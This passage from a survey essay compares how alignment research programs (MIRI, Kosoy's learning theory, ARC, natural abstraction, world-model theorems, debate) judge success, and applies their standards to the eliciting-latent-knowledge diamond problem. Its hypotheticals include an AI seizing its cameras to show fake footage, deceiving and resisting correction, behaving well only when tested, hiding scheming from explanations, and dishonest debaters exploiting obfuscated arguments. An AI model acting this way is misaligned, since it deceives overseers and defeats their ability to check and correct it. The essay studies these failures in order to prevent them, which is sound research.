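
By MIRI's standard this was a success, even though Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and cannot choose which questions to work on. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), also describes the algorithm as a partial solution and adds that polynomial time is not essential to the definition.

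The result fits Kuhn's description of work modeled on an exemplar. In a 1926 essay, Frank Ramsey defended the laws of probability by arguing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens (a Dutch book). Bruno de Finetti made the same argument in the 1930s. The MIRI group kept the argument but required a reasoner to be safe only from bets that an efficient algorithm could find.

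Failure is harder to define in this program. One clear test is whether an algorithm can compute or at least approximate a proposal's probabilities, and an earlier proposal by Marcus Hutter and others had already failed it. But there is no test for when a confusion has ended, so two theorists can accept every theorem in the paper and still disagree about whether they now understand logical uncertainty.

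MIRI no longer runs the program. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations researchers. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* lists alignment research among MIRI's past outputs, and a book and governance work among its recent ones. The research continues elsewhere. Dovetail still frames its problems as searches for definitions. Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, reports in *Understanding Trust project update* that he worked through 2025 with four mentees, two of whom coauthored a paper on trust. In this literature, trust mostly means an agent's justified reliance on its own future versions or on a successor it builds.

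### The learning-theoretic agenda: a bound on regret

Vanessa Kosoy's program also starts from informal wishes about how an agent should behave, but a definition is only the middle of the job. The theorist has to turn the wish into a formal property and then prove that some algorithm has it. The usual form of the proof is a bound on regret, which is the reward an agent loses because it had to learn about its environment instead of knowing it from the start. If V is the average reward per round that the best policy would earn, and rₜ is the reward the agent gets in round t, its regret after T rounds is:

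Regret(T) = T × V − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

An agent learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than T, because the loss per round then shrinks toward zero.

An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses are sets of distributions, so V becomes the best reward that an agent that knew the true set could guarantee, even under the least favorable distribution in it.

A row of K slot machines is the simplest case. In each round Nature may choose any reward distribution that the rules allow for each machine, and it may take the whole history into account. Let mᵢ be the lowest average reward that the rules allow for machine i, so that V is the largest of these numbers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an algorithm that statisticians already use for hostile environments guarantees:

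Regret(T) ≤ √(2TK ln K)

The standard proof compares the agent with the best single machine, given the rewards Nature chose. The machine with the largest mᵢ must give an average reward of at least V, so the same bound holds against V. With ten machines, the agent falls short of V by at most about 0.068 per round over 10,000 rounds, and by at most about 0.0068 per round over a million.

Real problems have more structure than this, because one decision can reveal something about others. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a general theory for such cases by extending one that learning theorists already had for ordinary hypotheses. Its upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine exactly which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows as T raised to some power less than one. In two special cases,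 the paper improves on the best published bounds.

The abstract reports those improvements but states that the paper does not address computational efficiency. This matters more to Kosoy's program than it would to agent foundations, because she wants algorithms that an agent with limited resources could run. The result is therefore incomplete by her own standard, which also makes clear what is missing.

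Failure is also well defined, because a theorist can prove that no algorithm meets a desideratum. Suppose an agent faces two buttons and doesn't know which is which. One gives a reward of 1 in every round from then on, and the other destroys all future reward. Whatever strategy the agent uses, it has at least a one-half chance of pressing the fatal button first in at least one of the two possible worlds. Its expected regret in that world is at least T/2 over T rounds, which grows linearly with T, so no agent can learn to do well in every environment if some contain traps like this one. A theorist who wants a regret bound has to assume there are no traps or change the desideratum, for example by giving the agent an adviser who knows which actions are dangerous.

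Much of this is normal science in Kuhn's sense. Learning theorists who have never heard of alignment can check the bound and compare it with earlier ones. But their expertise doesn't help them judge whether the desideratum captures what people want from a safe AI system, and the proof cannot show this either.

### ARC: no plausible story of failure

Paul Christiano described a different standard in his 2021 essay *My research methodology*. He calls a system egregiously misaligned if it deliberately deceives people and resists correction. He wants a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story in which it produces such a system. The method must also be competitive, so that developers who use it don't get much weaker or costlier systems.

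Christiano alternates between proposing an algorithm and trying to break it. One of his examples is a system that predicts what its cameras will show if it carries out a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans that will get high ratings. But the system may model the world more accurately than the raters do. It could then find a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows people fake footage, which might look better than any real outcome. This story is consistent with everything Christiano knows, which is enough for him to reject the algorithm and look for another, even though he does not claim that the failure is bound to happen.

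The failure stories also have to survive criticism. He withdrew one of his, in which an AI system simulates the whole world atom by atom, because a computer cannot run such a simulation of a world that includes the computer. A more modest version survived. If every proposal fails, he would try to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment may be impossible without further assumptions, and he counts that as a second kind of victory.

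Christiano thought there was a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. He expected convincing arguments and some years in which people looked for a failure without finding one, but not a proof of safety.

He models his approach on theoretical computer science, where people judge an algorithm by its worst case. He concedes that a computer scientist can write down the exact graph on which an algorithm is slow, while nobody can completely specify a story about the world. He compares his work to the beginnings of modern cryptography, when people told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret and only later arrived at formal definitions of security. The comparison gives some reason to hope that alignment will also arrive at formal definitions, but without them, outsiders in 2021 could apply ARC's standard only if they shared the group's sense of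 what is plausible.

The Alignment Research Center's later work is more formal. If researchers could explain why a neural network behaves well on its training data, they might be able to predict when it would stop behaving well. This plan assumes that such explanations exist. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper from the center, states that assumption as a mathematical conjecture. The conjecture is based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's remark that when an outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

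Consider a circuit C that turns strings of 3n bits into other strings of 3n bits and is reversible, so that different inputs always give different outputs. Some of its inputs end in n zeros. Suppose that none of them produces an output that also ends in n zeros. Call this property P. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and if the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a chance of 2^(−n) of producing such an output. The chance that none does is about:

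(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, the expected number of such outputs is about 1,024, and the chance of seeing none is around 1 in 10^445. Yet some circuits do have property P. The circuit that flips every bit, for example, obviously has it, because it turns a string that ends in zeros into one that ends in ones.

ARC conjectures that such a reason always exists and can be written down briefly. More exactly, it conjectures that there is a fast checking algorithm that takes a circuit and a piece of advice. For every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice makes the checker accept, while no advice makes it accept for 99 percent of random circuits.

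The last condition makes the conjecture believable. If the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every logical formula with no solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt that. Because ARC requires the checker to reject only 99 percent of random circuits, the advice can be strong evidence without being a proof.

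ARC has also said that if the conjecture is false for a nontrivial reason, its researchers might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in their sense and change direction. They had already discarded an earlier version, about circuits that always output 1, because a checker could pass by trying a few random inputs and ignoring the advice. The conjecture is precise enough for outsiders to work on. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form implies much stronger ones.

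In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more practical target. *Competing with sampling* explains that the usual way to estimate how often a system fails is to run it on random inputs, which is hopeless for very rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this can estimate each chance separately from about three million samples in all and multiply them to get 10^(−18), instead of needing around 10^18 samples.

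ARC's matching sampling principle is that, given a short explanation of a network, one can always estimate its average output at least as well as by sampling in the same time. If sampling uses 1/ε² inputs, the condition on the estimate is:

average squared error ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a term the Alignment Research Center admits it cannot define. Roughly, the estimator may not assume that inputs it has not examined resemble those it has. Suppose a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, but the estimator runs the network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would guess that the average is 1. Without further explanation of the network's behavior, a mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2^n, which counts the 100 observed outputs and keeps the prediction of 0 for the rest. This restriction makes sense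 if a network might behave well only when somebody is likely to be testing it, because the tested inputs would then be a poor guide to the others.

ARC has met its standard in one setting. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights. They start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate approximately how each layer changes it, keeping track of the averages, the covariances and, if necessary, finer statistics. For a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the time needed for a squared error of about ε² is proportional to:

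n²/ε² by sampling, and n/ε² by their method

The proof covers polynomial activation functions when ε² is at most about 1/n². In experiments on networks with 256 neurons per layer and a more common activation function, the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

This is a solution by a standard that anyone can apply, since a reader can compare the two errors. But random networks have learned nothing, so they contain none of the structure that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) most wants to explain. ARC researcher Michael Winer writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that they do not fully understand a single non-trivial case in which structure has to be found and fed into the estimate, and that continued failure there would be a "huge red flag". A critic wrote in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that an explanation of limited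 size would have to cover a network's hidden scheming, which contributes nothing to its performance in training, while leaving out countless other irrelevant details, and could not see how to do that. ARC later replied that in 2026 it had clearer and bolder answers, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

In *Returning to ARC*, written in 2026 when he came back as executive director, Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. He thinks that good explanations very probably exist, but he puts less than even odds on the second assumption, that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network. He adds that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance that it will know within six to twelve months, which gives outsiders a date on which to check, as few statements in alignment theory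 do.

### Natural abstraction: a concept that others must share

John Wentworth wants definitions too, and he thinks a good one should still work when someone optimizes hard against it. Suppose X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and an engineer tries to make a system hide X from an observer by penalizing any correlation between X and the system's messages. The system can still send X², which has zero correlation with X but reveals whether X is 0. Penalizing mutual information, the amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another, would have caught this leak, which is about 0.92 bits. Claude Shannon's information theory thus serves Wentworth as an exemplar of a correctly defined concept.

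He hopes to do the same for concepts in general. An AI system may think in terms that no human knows, and people could not even state what they want from it unless some of its internal variables matched theirs. *Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives conditions under which they must match. A latent variable is something that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Take two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, using different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

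- Mediation: once an agent knows Λ, neither part tells it anything more about the other. The error in this condition is the mutual information that remains, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε₁.
- Redundancy: an agent can work out Λ from either part alone. The error is the uncertainty about Λ that is left, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε₂ and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε₂.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 30 or 70 percent of the time, and let X₁ and X₂ be two separate runs of 100 flips. The coin's bias mediates exactly, because the two runs are independent given the bias. It is also redundant, because guessing the bias from the majority result in one run is wrong less than once in 10,000 times, which leaves less than 0.002 bits of uncertainty. The exact sequence of all 200 flips mediates too, but it isn't redundant, because one run doesn't reveal the other. A constant is trivially redundant but doesn't mediate, since knowing it leaves the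 runs dependent.

The central argument is short. Suppose the first agent uses a latent variable Λ that mediates with error ε₁, and the second uses a variable Λ′ that is redundant with error ε₂. The second agent could read Λ′ off X₁ and also off X₂, so Λ′ is something that the two parts have in common. But Λ already accounts for nearly everything they have in common, so it must nearly determine Λ′. The standard rules for entropy give:

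H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

If both variables are natural, the argument works in both directions, so each agent can translate the other's concept. For the coin, a translation would lose less than 0.004 bits. *Natural Latents* also proves that the conditions are necessary, in the sense that an agent who does not meet them has no guarantee that others can translate its concept.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to changes of scientific theory. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces variables that explain all the interactions between them, the old theory's natural latents will have counterparts in the new one. This is a reply to Kuhn, who doubted that scientists can fully translate concepts across a revolution. But it assumes that both sides divide up the observations the same way and make the same predictions about them. The early electricians who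 disagreed about whether the rebound of chaff was an electrical effect did not meet that condition.

The program could fail mathematically, if the error bounds are too loose to be useful when the conditions hold only approximately, as they always will in practice. It could also fail empirically, if capable AI systems turn out not to organize their knowledge around natural latents. The authors give intuitive reasons to expect that such systems will, for example that a system with limited internal bandwidth will prefer the smallest variable that still mediates. They describe the conditions as a first step.

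### World-model theorems: what any capable agent must have

Other theorists try to prove that agents cannot perform well without a certain internal feature. Ideally, the proof would assume only what an agent can do, not how it works. An early example is a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which people usually summarize as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system," though the proof establishes much less than that.

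Jonathan Richens and three co-authors proved a stronger version in *General agents contain world models* (2025). The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The rules do not change over time, though chance may affect what happens. One gives the agent goals made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent may be imperfect, as long as its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let p be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. By observing which choices the agent makes for different goals, one can then calculate an estimate p̂ that satisfies:

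|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that make the agent bet on how its environment will behave. Suppose action a leads to s′ with probability p = 0.3. We ask the agent to try a 100 times, and with its first move it must choose between two ways to succeed. Either s′ must follow at most k times, or it must follow more than k times. A competent agent will choose the second option when k is small and the first when k is large, switching near k = 30. We can therefore estimate p from where the agent switches, without seeing inside it.

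With p = 0.3 and no failures, the error is at most 0.065 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0065 for goals of 10,001 steps. If the agent achieves only 80 percent of the best possible success rate, the limit for 101 steps rises to 0.072. Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception, and the paper proves that one cannot recover useful probabilities from their choices.

The paper passed peer review at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to relax one of the first paper's less realistic assumptions, that the agent sees the complete state of its environment.

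The theorem shows that an agent's behavior over many goals carries the information in a world model. *General agents contain world models* argues in its conclusion that a network must therefore encode a model in its activations, because its behavior depends on them. The information must be there somewhere, but the theorem does not show that it is in a form an interpretability researcher could recognize, since a gigantic table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem.

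A result in this program would fail if an agent met the assumptions but lacked the feature. A correct proof rules out such a counterexample, so critics focus on the assumptions. A result could also fail by being too weak to use. Richens and his co-authors hope for practical methods of extracting world models from agents, which might improve safety, but their theorem does not supply one for large systems.

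### Debate: an honest strategy that wins at a fair price

When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, they took their standard from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory in which a weak verifier questions powerful parties who may lie. A protocol succeeds if an honest party can convince the verifier of a true answer and no dishonest party can convince it of a false one. In their theory, a judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, a very large class, if both debaters play perfectly.

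Perfect play is an unrealistic demand because real debaters have limited computing power. In what theorists call the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks a question into smaller claims, exactly one of which is false, in such a way that neither side can find the false one. For example, a dishonest debater might say that some enormous number is prime and support this with 100 claims of the form "it has no divisor in this range". The honest debater can show with a quick test that the number is composite. But she cannot find a divisor, so she has to guess which of the 100 claims to challenge, and she loses about 99 times in 100 even though she knows she is right.

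*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, still breaks the question into claims. The second, the estimator, now gives a probability for each claim instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

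In the example, the estimator can give each of the 100 claims a probability of 0.99. That implies one false claim on average, which agrees with her belief that the number is composite. The prover would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, but he can't tell the claims apart either, so he has no good way to choose one. Cryptography formalizes this idea as computational indistinguishability, which means that no efficient procedure can tell two things apart much better than by guessing.

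In the main theorem, the honest side wins using about as much computation as its opponent. The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, which means roughly that its conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its steps shift a little. For example, if there are q claims and each estimate is off by at most 1/q², the errors add up to at most 1/q, which a stable argument can tolerate. The guarantee does not cover true answers whose only supporting arguments are fragile, and nobody knows how many important questions have such answers.

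Researchers working on debate have an unusually good record of recognizing the program's failures. The obfuscated arguments problem became prominent in 2020, after researchers had tried debates between people. Supporters of debate accepted that it defeated the existing protocols, and it became the puzzle that the next protocols had to solve. The theorems do not show that training would produce debaters who follow the winning strategies, or that human judges are reliable even on the simplest claims, so fully meeting this standard would still provide only part of a safe system.

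### The six standards compared

| Program | What it accepts as a solution | What it would count as failure | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | A definition that removes a confusion, with proof that something satisfies it, even at unlimited computing cost | A paradox, or a definition that nothing computable meets; no clear test for remaining confusion | Developed at MIRI; its best-known result imitates Dutch book arguments |
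| Learning-theoretic agenda | A formal desideratum and an algorithm with a proven regret bound, preferably an efficient one | Proof that regret must grow as fast as time | Computational learning theory |
| ARC | A competitive method with no plausible failure story; more recently, estimates that match or beat sampling | A plausible failure story, a false conjecture, or no progress on trained networks | Worst-case analysis in computer science, loosely applied; the comparison with sampling is standard statistics |
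| Natural abstraction | A concept that other observers must share and that survives optimization | Useless error bounds, or AI systems that organize knowledge differently | Developed by Wentworth with tools from information theory |
| World-model theorems | Proof that every agent with a certain ability has a certain internal feature | A counterexample, or assumptions that no real agent meets | Reinforcement learning theory and older work on control |
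| Debate | A protocol in which the honest side wins at a cost similar to its opponent's | A cheap dishonest strategy that is too expensive to answer | Complexity theory and cryptography |

The learning-theoretic agenda and debate use standards taken almost whole from established fields, so their results are the easiest for outsiders to check. The world-model theorems are almost as easy to check, since a reinforcement learning theorist would recognize the environment, the form of the bound and the method of proof. ARC began with a loose analogy to computer science and has moved toward a standard that outsiders can apply, although its own researchers still have to judge what counts as "mechanistic". Researchers in agent foundations and natural abstraction borrowed mathematics and exemplars from established fields but had to develop their own standards of success.

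Symbolic generalizations are the part of Kuhn's disciplinary matrix that the programs most clearly share. They all use probability theory, and several define "efficient" as polynomial time without defending the definition. Many also share a model, in Kuhn's sense of a helpful comparison, in which an adversary tries to make the agent or the theorist fail. The traders in logical induction, Nature in infra-Bayesian theory, the failure stories in Christiano's method, and the dishonest debater all play this role.

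The theory programs also share values, especially proof and generality, but weigh them differently. Garrabrant and colleagues could present as their main finding an algorithm that nobody will ever run, whereas Christiano rejects an alignment method if it makes a system uncompetitive. Kosoy is somewhere between them, since she will publish a bound that ignores how much computation is needed but treats that as a problem still to be solved. Einstein and Bohr differed in a similar way over consistency, and people can work in one field despite such differences.

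The exemplars have much less in common. A newcomer to the learning-theoretic agenda works through problems about slot machines, and a newcomer to debate studies interactive proofs. Someone who joins Wentworth has to become fluent in arguments about entropy, and someone who joins ARC learns to estimate the behavior of random networks and circuits. All of them could follow one another's proofs with some effort, but none of these problems is yet one that all six programs would give to a beginner.

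## One problem judged by four standards

Researchers in several of these programs recognize one problem as their own. People want an AI system to protect or produce something in the world, such as a diamond, but the system represents the world in its own terms, and nobody knows which of those terms correspond to "diamond". MIRI researchers called this ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that a mind treats as existing. When ARC announced its version in 2021, it described the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the report itself, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) credited MIRI with having been interested in the problem long before them, and called Wentworth's version "essentially equivalent" to MIRI's.

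### A formula for making diamonds

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks for a formula for an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms, so the theorist can postpone questions about human values.

An obvious starting point is AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computer program that might be generating its sensory inputs and favors simple ones that have predicted well. It uses only the programs' predictions, not their internal workings. One program may contain a model of every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. AIXI can therefore maximize only some function of what it senses. If that function rewarded pictures of diamonds, AIXI could produce them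 by taking control of its own webcam.

*Ontology identification*, a page that develops the example, describes an attempted repair. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and restrict the agent to hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. They can then write a utility function that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbors. But the real universe does not consist of classical atoms. The simplest hypothesis left to the agent is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and it is not obvious what it would then do in ours.

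A person who learned nuclear physics would just decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. The page calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. According to the page, the problem should arise long before an AI system discovers new physics, since the system may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Nate Soares on related problems, in which an agent has to infer the universe that contains it and pursue goals there.

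One suggestion was to allow only hypotheses written in a rich causal language, in the hope that the best ones would already contain a category for diamond that people could look up. A diamond maximizer would still have to judge some cases, such as whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. *Ontology identification* compares this question to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people cannot settle by learning more about its brain.

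### A reporter for the vault

In ARC's version, an AI system called the SmartVault guards a diamond. Like the system in Christiano's camera example, it picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people, so it may tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. The predictor, the component that forecasts the video, must represent the tampering somehow to forecast the footage correctly. ARC wants to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions using the information the predictor represents.

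ARC wants the reporter to be a "direct translator". A person may think of the diamond as being in the vault or in a robber's bag, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. The direct translator would search those points for the diamond and report where it is in human terms. But training might instead produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video. Both reporters give the same answers in every situation that people understand, so correct labels for those situations do not favor either.

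ARC's researchers apply Christiano's method as a game in which a builder proposes training strategies and a breaker looks for a possible world that defeats them. The builder can ask for details and look for inconsistencies. The breaker has to show that the system gave a clearly wrong answer to a plain question even though it knew better. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they expect to recognize it in clear cases and think they will have made significant progress once only debatable cases are left.

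The last exchange below comes from ARC's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for solutions.

| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence | The human simulator answers all of them correctly too |
| Have one person tamper with the vault in ways that would fool another, and let the first supply the labels | The reporter simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of |
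| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding of the vault | The predictor's training may uncover facts more cheaply than assisted science can |
| Penalize complicated reporters | If the predictor is large enough, translating it is more complicated than simulating a person |
| Reward reporters whose answers vary more | The reporter picks at random among the stories that fit the video |

A subtler proposal is to check whether the reporter's answers make sense together. Suppose a certain pattern of memory access often lets the SmartVault corrupt the camera. When this pattern occurs, the predictor assigns a 49 percent chance to tampering and a 1 percent chance to the vault defending the diamond. The camera will therefore show a diamond about half the time. A person who does not know what the pattern does will find the two explanations equally likely. A human simulator will report tampering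 in about 25 percent of cases and a safe diamond in about 25 percent, but both together in only 0.5 percent, since either one is enough to explain the video. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6 percent of cases. This mismatch could be used to detect the simulator.

The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to fake the missing correlation with little compute, using a model much smaller than the predictor. Christiano and colleagues did not consider their case against consistency checks conclusive, and Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists. ARC's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault, where the aim is to distinguish cases in which the predictor predicts that the diamond will remain from cases in which it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras.

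### A learner that cannot see its reward

By the standard of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a solution would be an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time in every environment of a stated class. A simplified vault shows how much depends on the class. In each round the system chooses plan A or plan B. One plan protects the diamond and earns a reward of 1, while the other replaces it with a perfect fake and earns nothing. The camera shows the same picture either way. An algorithm that sees only the camera must behave identically whichever plan is the honest one. If it chooses A in a fraction q of the T rounds, its expected regret is:

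(1 − q)T if A is honest, or qT if B is honest

At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no algorithm can learn to protect the diamond from the camera alone. But suppose a guard can open the vault and test the stone, which adds c to the regret. One test then reveals which plan is honest, and total regret is at most 1 + c however long the system runs. This guarantee holds only in worlds where the system cannot fool the guard. A learning theorist would have to state that assumption, whereas ARC's breaker would attack it.

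### Judging the translation theorem

*Natural Latents* proposes one answer to this problem, in the form of a theorem. The two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent variable is natural, then any variable Bob uses to explain what X₁ and X₂ share must determine Alice's variable.

The theorem succeeds by Wentworth's standard, and no weaker condition would guarantee a translation. Bob can use X₁ as his variable, since X₁ trivially explains whatever it has in common with X₂, or he can use X₂ for the same reason. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her variable on their own.

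The same argument shows why the theorem does not solve ARC's problem. If X₁ determines Alice's variable, anyone who shares her predictions and reasons well enough can infer it from X₁. Let X₁ and X₂ be morning and evening footage from the vault. Suppose the diamond is real on 90 percent of days, a perfect fake on 5 percent, and missing on 5 percent. "The camera shows a diamond" is natural, because either recording is enough to tell whether it is true and it explains everything the recordings share. "The diamond is real" is not natural, because the footage doesn't settle it. An agent starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is real and still has 0.28 bits on average after seeing the footage, all of it about whether the stone is a fake. So the theorem guarantees a translation of "the camera shows a diamond", which a human simulator would report anyway.

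Other observables would help. If people test the stone's hardness in the morning and its density in the evening, and no fake passes either test, the state of the diamond becomes natural over the two results. But the SmartVault might tamper with these instruments too, and Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on adding more sensors. X₁ and X₂ could instead be two halves of the stone, but then people would need to know which parts of the AI's model describe those halves, which is the original problem.

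ARC also requires answers that take a reasonable amount of computation, and the theorem puts no limit on computation. For example, an encrypted message and the public key used to encrypt it determine the original text, so no uncertainty remains in the theorem's sense, but recovering the text may take too much computation to be practical. In any case, ARC was already willing to assume that a translation exists, and it wants to know how to train a system to use it.

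The theorem does better by MIRI's standard, which allows unlimited computing power. It offers a condition for utility rebinding, which had no candidate formula before. Suppose a stone's material can be identified from either half of the stone, and explains everything the halves have in common. Then a new physical theory that explains what the halves have in common must also determine the material. A designer would still have to specify which natural latent the agent should maximize, and whether carbon-14 counts.

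A deeper difficulty is that the theorem's error bound is an average over the situations the agents expect, and an agent's own actions can change which situations occur. If the AI's concept of diamond differs from ours in one case in 1,000, the remaining uncertainty can be as little as 0.011 bits. But an agent that searches for the easiest way to make "diamonds" may find that one case and fill the universe with it. Wentworth should care about this as well, since he wants definitions that survive optimization.

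By the learning-theoretic standard, the theorem starts too late, because Alice and Bob have already finished learning. Still, a learning theorist could use its error bound. An agent that makes its best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half its remaining uncertainty in bits. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's actions do not affect how often each situation occurs, an uncertainty of ε bits about the relevant concept adds at most:

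regret from mistranslation ≤ εT / 2

*Natural Latents* gives an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the majority result, then repeats the process. The bias determines the majority result of a batch to within about 0.12 bits. An agent that had to guess the majority from the bias would lose at most 0.06 per round, but its total loss could grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, which Kosoy would count as a failure. The error, ε, shrinks with more flips, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number. If new evidence reduced ε at that rate from round to round, the total loss would grow only as √T. Someone would still have to prove that a learner reduces ε this quickly.

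### Two kinds of objection

Some objections are that the theorem's assumptions may not hold for real systems. An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the two parts are otherwise independent. Approximate ones are more common. For example, distant chunks of a gas in equilibrium all reveal its temperature and have little else in common. But the error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500. The assumption of agreement on predictions may also fail for the systems that cause concern, if they predict the world better than people do.

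Researchers can investigate these questions by looking inside AI systems. Wentworth expects natural abstraction to basically work, but he gives perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is right and it does not. Yudkowsky has replied that his doubts are partly about reflective concepts, such as human values or corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction), whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them as well as on the outside world. Diamonds are an easier case, so success with them would not resolve those doubts.

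Other objections would stand even if research on neural networks confirmed every assumption. A theorem about two finished models is not a training strategy, an agent or a learning algorithm. A researcher who objects for this reason may still find the theorem useful as a step toward the kind of result she wants.

ARC's objection to relying on natural concepts is harder to classify. *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists "arbitrarily severe" mismatches between the AI's concepts and ours as a feature of a hard case. Even if Wentworth found natural latents in every network anyone had built, the breaker could still describe a network without them. Some researchers who think about ARC's problem hope that natural abstraction will make it easier in practice, but they acknowledge that relying on it means giving up the worst-case assumption.

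### What the researchers said to each other

Soares, a MIRI researcher who shares the hope behind Wentworth's program, studied an earlier version of its mathematics and was unimpressed. The main theorem needed infinitely many variables, so he could not see what it implied about an ordinary concept like "window" when there are only finitely many windows. He thought a repaired theorem might teach him something. *Natural Latents* needs only two observables and has bounds for approximate cases, which answers that complaint. Soares also could not see how the theorem would lead to the larger goal, and a better bound doesn't address that. Still, he identified a defect that members of Wentworth's program later avoided, so MIRI and Wentworth's program share some standards.

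Soares and Christiano found less common ground. *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares 2022) argued that most research neglects the danger that an AI system's abilities may suddenly generalize far beyond its training while its alignment does not. His objection to ARC's plan was that the new abilities might not come from gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, just as human technology accumulated in culture instead of genes. A reporter trained by gradient descent might then no longer keep up with the system.

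Christiano replied that this amounted to saying either that ARC might fail to solve its problem or that a reporter would also have to follow other kinds of learning. He found the discussion too vague to help him understand why the problem is hard, but conceded that Soares could reasonably say the same about ARC's hopes of solving it.

Wentworth raised a different criticism, suggesting that ARC was assuming that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem was not itself the hard part. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant that a researcher can give examples of a difficulty and show how it defeats particular approaches, even without a formal statement. This largely satisfied Wentworth, so their dispute had partly been about the meaning of "concrete".

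### The six pairs of standards

| Standards | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI and natural latents | Stages of one problem | A diamond maximizer needs a rule for finding diamonds in its model, and natural latents could be part of that rule |
| MIRI and learning theory | Stages of one problem | Regret compares a learner with the best policy for some goal, and MIRI's formula would define the goal |
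| Learning theory and natural latents | Partly translatable | Uncertainty in bits limits the loss per round, as long as the agent's actions do not change the odds |
| Learning theory and ARC | Translatable once someone fixes the class of predictors | A counterexample becomes a member of the class on which the reporter never stops making costly mistakes |
| ARC and natural latents | Conflict | Wentworth accepts a regularity found in real systems, while ARC wants a method that works without it |
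| MIRI and ARC | Conflict | MIRI wants a definition before a method, while ARC looks for a method and leaves "knowledge" undefined |

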